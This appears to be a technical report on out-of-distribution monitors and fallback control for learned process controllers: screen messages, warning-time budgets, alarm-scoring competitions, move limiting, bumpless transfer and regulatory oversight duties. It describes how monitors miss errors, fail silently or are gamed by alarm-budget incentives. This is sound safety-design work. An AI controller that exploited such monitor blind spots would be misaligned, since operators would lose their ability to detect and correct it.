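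A variable's traditional contribution to SPE is the square of its reconstruction error. Alcala and Qin show that these contributions can rank the wrong variable first no matter how large the fault is. Suppose a PCA model of three variables leaves out one component, whose squared weights are 0.64, 0.25 and 0.11. If only the third sensor is wrong, the contributions are in the ratio 64 to 25 to 11, so the first sensor's contribution is almost six times that of the faulty one. The reconstruction-based method gives all three the same contribution, which avoids the wrong ranking but doesn't identify the faulty sensor.

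Alcala and Qin prove that their method never ranks a single faulty sensor below a healthy one if every healthy reading equals its average. This guarantee doesn't cover the faulty meter in the table because the steam is above its average. In their simulation of a six-variable process, the method identified the faulty sensor in 90.9% of the faults that SPE detected, compared with 78.3% for traditional contributions. Combining SPE with T² raised these figures to 97.9% and 95.3%.

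Two simultaneous faults are much harder to identify than one. In *Contribution plots for Statistical Process Control*, Van den Kerkhof, Vanlaer and colleagues simulated pairs of sensor faults and found that traditional SPE contributions were correct at most 7% of the time. Ranking the variables by their individual deviations worked better overall. The researchers recommend using a combined score to detect a problem and individual deviations to locate it, unless the principal components have a clear physical meaning.

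That advice works for the second row of the table but not the first, where neither reading is unusual alone. The screen should therefore show each variable's deviation alongside its contribution. The published tests used simulated sensor faults, but a change such as fouling may have no faulty variable to find.

### Three states on the column's screen

Suppose the column's feed drops from 100 to 60 t/h at 14:00. The usual steam rule still holds, so the controller supplies 12 t/h of steam and the bottom stays at 120 °C, above its lower safe limit of 115 °C. At 14:40, the controller wrongly starts cutting the steam by 0.1 t/h each minute, which is a normal size for a move.

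| State | Text on the screen |
|---|---|
| Familiar, 13:50 | "No unfamiliar feed or steam conditions detected. Last check 13:50. Learned controller on." |
| Advisory, 14:05 | "Feed unusually low: 60 t/h since 14:00, steady. Training data include about 30 minutes this low. Feed meter agrees with product flows. Controller is holding steam at 12 t/h, normal for this feed. Watch bottom temperature." |
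| Takeover requested, 14:50 | "Switch to fallback control by 15:00. Bottom temperature forecast to fall below 115 °C at 15:07. Controller has cut steam from 12 to 11 t/h since 14:40 and is still cutting. Feed still unusually low. Feed meter agrees with product flows. Recent temperature forecasts accurate." |

The takeover message begins with the response because the operator may have time to read only one line. The deadline is seven minutes before the column would reach the limit, to give the column time to recover.

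An advisory starts when D² has stayed above 13.8 for five minutes and ends when D² has stayed below 9 for 15 minutes. With the usual steam flow, a drop in feed therefore triggers the advisory below about 63 t/h, and the feed must rise above 70 t/h to clear it. The gap between the thresholds and the delays keep the advisory from flickering.

To check whether a takeover request is needed, the program runs the plant model forward once a minute with the moves the controller would make. The request appears if three runs in a row cross a safe limit within 20 minutes, or if an advisory is active and the steam valve has been fully open or shut for three minutes. The forecast can trigger a request from the familiar state without an advisory first, because a controller can go wrong in familiar conditions.

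The score alone would not have helped the operator much at 14:50. It had risen only from 16 to 20 since the controller began cutting steam, while the temperature was on course to cross its limit. The forecast could also be wrong in these conditions, so the message includes the forecast's recent accuracy.

If neither trigger has applied for ten minutes and nobody has taken over, the request ends. The screen returns to the advisory or familiar state, depending on the score, and the time of the request stays visible until the operator acknowledges it. After a takeover, the message changes to "Fallback control on. Feed still unusually low." The learned controller returns only when the operator selects it. The screen offers that option after D² has stayed below 9 for 15 minutes and the forecasts are within limits.

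The limits, delays and wording here are untested design choices, but an existing training exercise suggests a way to test them. *Shadow operator* (2023) describes a program for air separation plants that runs a predictive controller in a normal mode or one of nine faulty modes, chosen at random. The operator can leave the controller on, which is the default, or take away its control. In one faulty case, a flow rose correctly from 18,000 to 19,000 cubic metres per hour, but two related flows did not follow as they should have.

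Researchers could run the same kind of exercise with and without the OOD messages, and count correct and needless takeovers separately.

### When the indicator is quiet

Operators may take the absence of a warning as proof that the controller is safe. A feed of 135 t/h with the usual 27 t/h of steam gives a D² of 12.25, which is below the limit. If the column floods at a feed of 130 t/h, the display would remain in the familiar state while the column flooded, unless the forecast predicted trouble.

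A controller can also be wrong in familiar conditions, like the one that learned the effect of reflux backwards. Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *Do You Know When You Don’t Know Something?* (2024) points out that OOD detection would miss such errors in image classifiers too.

In the silent trial described earlier, three of eight controller errors came without a warning. If that trial lasted 90 days, an operator could expect an error without a warning about once a month. This rate is useful for training, although three errors are too few to estimate it precisely.

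The wording and colour should not suggest more than the monitor has checked. "No unfamiliar feed or steam conditions detected" is better than "AI safe", and a neutral colour is probably better than green. The details page should list what the monitor cannot detect, such as a change in feed composition. Ordinary temperature and pressure alarms must keep working whatever the OOD score is. These are also design recommendations that have not been directly tested in control rooms.

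### When the indicator has failed

A failed out-of-distribution (OOD) monitor can look the same as a working one that has detected nothing. If it stops at 14:12, the screen may keep showing the last result, "No unfamiliar conditions detected", for hours. The display should check the time of the latest score and, after three missed updates, replace the message with "OOD monitor unavailable since 14:12. Conditions not checked."

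As well as checking for a current timestamp, the program should check that the monitor's inputs are changing normally and that its training table matches the controller version. A monitor with a current timestamp may still be calculating scores from frozen readings or comparing readings with the training table of an older controller. If either the input check or the table check fails, the screen should show the monitor as unavailable and give the reason.

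Cho and Lee's prototype displays sensor checks only when it finds a fault. This saves room, but the operator can't tell a passed check from one that never ran. A small line reading "Sensor checks passed 14:10" would fix this.

Plants already have conventions for equipment that monitors its own condition. NAMUR, an association of automation users in the process industries, covers self-monitoring sensors and actuators in its recommendation NE 107, according to its *NE 107 has been revised*. Process Technology Online's *more efficient maintenance of field devices* lists the NE 107 colours as green for a valid signal, blue for maintenance required, yellow for out of specification, orange for a functional check and red for a malfunction.

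An OOD monitor could use categories similar to those in NE 107, although NE 107 applies to field devices, so extending it to monitoring software is an inference. The monitor's own health and the plant's condition need separate symbols. Otherwise, a yellow mark could mean either an unfamiliar feed or an unreliable monitor.

The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, has studied how degraded displays and instruments affect operators, and has added guidance on detecting such problems to its interface review guidelines. One practical way to check an OOD monitor is to send it an artificial state, such as 85 t/h of feed with 23 t/h of steam, and see whether the advisory appears on the screen. The screen should label this as a test, and the artificial readings must never reach the controller.

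## How early must the warning come, and what should the controller do until someone takes over?

A warning is early enough if the plant can recover before it reaches a limit. Before then, the monitor has to detect the problem, the operator has to notice the message, find the cause and act, and the plant has to respond.

### A budget that is five minutes short

Suppose a change in steam flow takes 15 minutes to affect the temperature at the bottom of the example column. At 14:00 the learned controller wrongly starts cutting the steam flow by a sixth of a tonne per hour every minute. The bottom begins to cool at 14:15 and falls from 120 °C to its safe limit of 115 °C at 14:30.

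| Step | Minutes | Finished at |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor detects the unusual steam flow | 8 | 14:08 |
| The operator notices the warning | 2 | 14:10 |
| The operator finds the cause and switches to fallback control | 10 | 14:20 |
| The bottom temperature responds | 15 | 14:35 |

These steps take 35 minutes, but the column allows only 30. Even if fallback control restores full steam flow at 14:20, the earlier cuts will still cool the bottom of the column to about 113.3 °C. The last moment to act is 14:15, when the temperature has only just begun to fall, so an ordinary low-temperature alarm would come too late.

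Warning five minutes earlier would close the gap, but it is hardly practical. At 14:03 the steam is only 0.5 t/h low, and about one normal minute in six is at least that low. Other changes are easier:

| Change | Minutes needed | Minutes available | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| The warning names the response, so diagnosis and action take 4 minutes instead of 10 | 29 | 30 | The named response may be wrong |
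| The operator cuts the feed, which warms the bottom within 8 minutes | 28 | 30 | Lost production |
| The column normally runs at 122 °C | 35 | 36 | Higher steam use all year |
| The program halves the controller's moves from 14:08 | 35 | 37 | Correct moves are also halved |
| The program switches to fallback control at 14:08 | 23 | 30 | Every false warning causes a switch |

A margin of a minute or two is not enough, because these are typical times and an operator who is on the telephone may take ten minutes to notice a message. Engineers should allow for slow responses, measured in drills if possible. They can also combine naming the response with halving the moves, which leaves eight minutes to spare.

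### Operators who rarely run the plant by hand

The ten minutes for diagnosis and action apply to an operator who is used to running the column. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation deprives operators of the daily practice that keeps them skilled, then requires them to take over when conditions are unusually hard. An operator who is out of practice needs longer to recall how the column reacts to a manual change.

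The operator also needs time to find out what state the column is in. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes operators who are "out of the loop". They have stopped following the process closely, and when they have to intervene, they don't know what or where the problem is. If both effects together add five minutes, the column's shortfall doubles to ten minutes. The driving experiments described earlier can't give a better figure, because those drivers had seconds to react and could see the road.

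*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written by the US cybersecurity agency CISA with agencies from six other countries, also warns that heavy reliance on AI can erode manual skills. It recommends training staff to check an AI's output against other sensors or their own senses, and to know what to do when the output is wrong. A plant could also run the column under fallback control for one shift a month. It would lose some of the savings from the learned controller, but operators would get practice and could check whether the fallback still works.

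### A competition with a limited attention budget

The most detailed attempt to score early warnings from a learned controller comes from electricity grids. RTE, which operates France's transmission grid, organises a competition called Learning to Run a Power Network, in which programs called agents keep a simulated grid working. In the 2021 edition, which had 100 participants, agents also had to warn an operator before failing. No person received these warnings, and Marot and colleagues represented the operator's available attention as a number.

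The agents controlled part of a standard test grid in 24 scenarios, each lasting up to a week and divided into five-minute steps. They could reroute power or change the generators' output. About once a day, a simulated opponent disconnected a power line for two to eight hours. An overload could then disconnect more lines, and the run failed if the grid could no longer meet all the demand.

Each alarm used one unit of the attention budget. The budget recovered by 1.5 units a day and could not exceed three. An agent could therefore raise three alarms in quick succession, but it then had to wait 16 hours for a fourth.

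An alarm was valid if it came between 10 and 60 minutes before a failure, and the ideal was 35 minutes. Marot and colleagues reasoned that an operator with less than ten minutes could not study the problem, and that an alarm more than an hour ahead was too unselective. They give the score for a valid alarm as

score = 100 × (1 − |35 − t|/25) × F,

where t is the number of minutes between the alarm and the failure. F is 1 if the agent named the right one of three regions of the grid and 0.67 if it did not. An alarm 25 minutes ahead that named the right region would score 60. A run with no failure scored 100, and a failure without a valid alarm scored −200. The alarm score made up 30% of the total, and the cost of running the grid made up the rest.

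The two best agents each completed 16 of the 24 scenarios. The winner, with a total score of 57.45, gave a valid alarm before five of its eight failures. The runner-up, with 47.63, did so before four of its eight. But eight of the nine valid alarms appear to have named the wrong region. This inference relies on a version of the formula that squares the fraction |35 − t|/25, which fits the published scores for individual alarms.

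The winner raised 0.63 alarms a day, or roughly 80 over all the test runs, which is about 16 for each failure it correctly predicted. Some of the other alarms may have been reasonable at the time, because the agent can recover from a situation that looked hopeless. But an operator who got 16 alarms per failure would probably learn to ignore them, as the participants in the cry-wolf experiments did.

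For most of the missed failures, the alarm came only ten minutes ahead, often just after the grid lost a high-voltage line. In one scenario, the runner-up raised its last alarm 75 minutes before the failure and had no budget left for another. It had less than one unit of alarm budget 10% of the time, compared with 1.5% for the winner.

The winning agent raised alarms sparingly, partly because it planned ahead. When a line was overloaded, it searched up to four steps ahead for actions that would relieve the line, and raised an alarm only if it found none. The runner-up relied more on simple rules and reacted quickly to any overload. The forecast check behind the column's takeover request works similarly to the winner's search.

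Marot and colleagues then tested how well simple rules could warn of failure. One rule raised an alarm whenever a line was out of service and another was overloaded. It gave valid alarms in 14 of 24 scenarios for an agent that did nothing, but in only 10 for an expert agent that corrected many overloads. Adding simulated line losses raised these numbers to 21 and 13. The expert agent's failures were harder to warn of because it dealt with the obvious problems and failed in more complicated ways. The same may be true of a good plant controller, so engineers can't assume that a monitor tuned on a weak controller will work for a better one.

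An important gap in the design is that a run without a failure scored 100 no matter how many needless alarms the agent raised, so only the budget discouraged them. Once the budget ran out, agents could raise no more alarms. A plant could reasonably limit advisories this way, but it should never block a takeover request.

### How the 2023 version changed the incentives

The 2023 competition asked for a different kind of warning. An agent had to identify, in advance, lines whose loss it would not be able to handle. RTE's *Source code for grid2op.Reward.alertReward* gives the default points after an attack on a line:

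| | The grid survives the next hour | The grid blacks out within the hour |
|---|---|---|
| The agent sent no alert | +1 | −10 |
| The agent sent an alert before the attack | −1 | +2 |

A needless alert now directly lowers the score. If the chance of a blackout after the attack is p, an alert earns 3p − 1 points on average and silence earns 1 − 11p, so an alert scores better when p is above 1/7, or about 14%. This may be a sensible penalty for a blackout, but it could still reward more false alerts than people tolerated in the laboratory work described earlier.

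Artelys, whose agent won the competition, reports in its white paper *Artificial agents designed to run a power network* (2024) that the agent scored 61.13 for anticipating its own failures, against 48.97 and 46.55 for the next two. The runner-up ran the grid slightly better and wasted less renewable power, so the warnings decided first place. Engineers should therefore test a controller's warnings separately from its control performance.

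### Smaller moves and holding still

The controller keeps moving valves while the operator works through the first 20 minutes of the budget. Making its moves smaller as conditions become less familiar can limit the damage. In their patent, Keeler and colleagues calculate validity from the amount of nearby training data. They suggest making 50% of a proposed change at one threshold, 25% at a second and 0% at a third. A proposed steam increase of 0.8 t/h would become 0.4 t/h, 0.2 t/h or nothing.

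The time this gains depends on the mistake. In the 14:00 example, the controller cuts the steam by a fixed amount each minute, so halving the cuts gains seven minutes. But suppose the controller sets a target of 24 t/h when the column needs 20 t/h, and recalculates the remaining difference every minute. Half-size moves still cover 97% of the distance to that target in five minutes. Engineers can prevent this by also limiting the total change, for example to 1 t/h from the steam flow at the time of the warning.

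Having the controller make smaller moves is unsafe when the plant needs a large one. If a reaction is releasing heat faster than the cooling removes it, a controller that makes only a quarter of the right correction may let the temperature run away. An unfamiliar state is also more likely than a familiar one to need an unusual move.

Reducing the moves to 0% holds the last output. If the program did this at 14:08 in the example, the bottom would cool to about 117.3 °C and stay there, because the controller's own cuts were the only problem. Holding is much worse when something else is changing. If the feed drops from 100 to 60 t/h while the steam stays at 20 t/h, the column gets 8 t/h more steam than it needs, which is enough to warm the bottom by 16 °C at the usual gain.

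A learned controller that supplies setpoints can hold its last one while the PID loop below it continues to correct disturbances. But if the controller moves a valve directly, there is no feedback once it stops, so holding the valve in position works for a few minutes at best, unless another loop is ready to take over.

### Returning toward familiar conditions

The controller can also bring the plant back to a state that the training data cover. Artelys built a separate part of its agent for this, which undoes earlier changes to restore the initial configuration when the grid is running normally. It can also do so in one zone while another needs corrective action. The agent simulates each action before carrying it out.

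In the column, a program could lower the feed from 125 t/h towards 110 t/h, where the controller has far more training data and the plant is easier for the operator to run. The program should use a fixed, tested ramp rate, because the learned controller has little basis for choosing how to change the feed in conditions its training data barely covers.

Returning the plant to a familiar operating point can still be dangerous. If the feed is high because an upstream tank is nearly full, reducing the feed may overflow the tank. If the steam valve is sticking, returning to the old valve command won't restore the old flow. Conditions along the route may also be worse than those at the start, as when a column that makes two products, at 80 and 120 t/h, has to pass through the rates in between. An automatic return suits cases where engineers have checked both the target and the route to it.

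### Fallback control without a jump

The most complete response is to switch to fallback control, but a careless switch can itself upset the plant. Suppose the learned controller is supplying 24 t/h of steam while the idle fallback PID loop still has its output set to 20 t/h. Switching would immediately cut the steam by 4 t/h and eventually cool the bottom by 8 °C.

Control engineers avoid this with bumpless transfer. While the fallback loop is on standby, it continually copies the actual output and adjusts its stored error total to match. When it takes over, it starts from 24 t/h and changes the output gradually. If its setpoint differs from the current temperature, the program also starts the setpoint at that temperature and ramps it to the target.

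A smooth switch starts from the learned controller's last output. If that output is dangerous, such as a fully open steam valve on a flooding column, a gradual correction may be too slow, and the PID loop may make the flooding worse by adding steam. In that case the plant needs a flooding procedure or its interlocks. Engineers should also run fallback control through the same simulated tests as the learned controller, including the stuck feed meter.

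### DeepMind's cooling system

The best-known system to combine several of these responses controls the cooling of Google's data centres. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes how the system reads thousands of sensors every five minutes and uses neural networks to predict how possible actions would affect energy use. It then chooses the action with the lowest predicted use among those that satisfy the safety constraints. An earlier version only recommended actions, but operators found that carrying them out took too much effort.

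Google's data centre AI calculates its confidence in each possible action and discards those with low confidence. It checks the chosen action against limits set by the operators, and the data centre's local control system checks it again. If the AI violates a safety constraint, the system switches smoothly and automatically to a neutral state. Operators can also return control to conventional rules at any time. Google kept the AI within a narrower operating range than it might have used, and accepted smaller savings as a result. Even so, Gamble and Gao report average energy savings of about 30% after some months.

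In this account, actions with low confidence are removed from the list, and the AI is removed from control if a constraint is violated. This is sensible because unfamiliar conditions are often harmless, while a broken limit rarely is. But discarding uncertain actions protects only against mistakes that come with low confidence, so it would not have helped with the five policies that all agreed on adding steam to a flooding column. A plant also needs a rule for when every available action has low confidence, and doing nothing may be the worst choice.

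Gamble and Gao give no figures for discarded actions or automatic switches, so their account shows that the safeguards were practical but not how often they prevented problems. Cooling is also a favourable case because a data centre can usually fall back on running more cooling than it needs, which wastes electricity but protects the servers. Many chemical processes, by contrast, have no neutral state that is safe in all conditions.

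### Should the switch be automatic?

Automatic fallback saves the 12 minutes that the operator needs in the example, and it works just as well at night. When the fallback is safe, an occasional false warning does little harm. With one false warning a week and two hours under fallback control each time, the column would run without the learned controller just over 1% of the time. A monitor that flags 1% of minutes would give 14 false warnings a day, which would make automatic switching useless.

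The case for letting a human decide is strongest when the fallback may be the wrong choice. An operator may know something that no OOD score contains, such as that the feed meter is faulty, that maintenance staff are working on the steam line, or that the unfamiliar feed is a planned trial. Automatic backups can also fail, as the laboratory robot's sometimes did.

A deadline can combine the two. At 14:08 the program warns the operator and halves the controller's moves. The message shows the fallback and a countdown to an automatic switch at 14:13. The operator can switch sooner, choose another response or postpone the switch for a few minutes. If nobody responds, the bottom cools to about 116.5 °C and then recovers. The learned controller still returns only when the operator selects it, so the plant can't alternate between controllers during the diagnosis.

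This arrangement is safe only if the fallback is the better choice when nobody answers. It probably is for a fouled heater or a drifting setpoint, but the default for flooding should be the flooding procedure. Units that change too fast for any operator to respond need hard limits on the controller's moves and an independent shutdown system instead.

### What current rules and guidance ask

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must enable the people overseeing a system to understand its limits, detect anomalies and unexpected performance, remain aware that they may rely on it too much, and override it or stop it in a safe state. An OOD indicator could help them detect anomalies, though the article doesn't mention one. For a plant controller, a safe stop has to include working fallback control,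 since the column keeps running when the AI stops.

These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, a recent amendment delayed them to December 2027 for systems listed in the Act's Annex III, which include critical infrastructure, and to August 2028 for those covered by Annex I, on regulated products. *Article 113* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives the Annex III date as 2 December 2027.

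Many learned plant controllers may never be covered by Annex III, which applies to safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, among other services. Under the European Union's amendment, a system intended only to optimise performance is not a safety component. A controller that saves steam in a butadiene plant would probably not be covered, although its mistakes could still be dangerous.

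The status of warning systems is less clear. Examples on the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page exclude a tool that only warns grid operators of likely outages and a system that detects anomalies for an operator to check. But they include a system that detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions about critical functions such as shutdown. A company selling an OOD indicator to a gas or electricity supplier would need legal advice on which example the indicator resembles.

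CISA's guidance is voluntary, but it addresses the problems of a control room more directly. CISA asks operators of critical infrastructure to set thresholds for returning to non-AI systems and to provide a way back to conventional automation or manual control. It also asks them to compare the number of false positives with the base rate of true ones, and to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, because problems can escalate before operators notice. A person can't approve every move of a controller that adjusts a valve once a minute, so a plant has to decide which moves need approval and how long the others may continue unchecked. CISA gives no figure for that time, which depends on how fast each unit can reach a limit.
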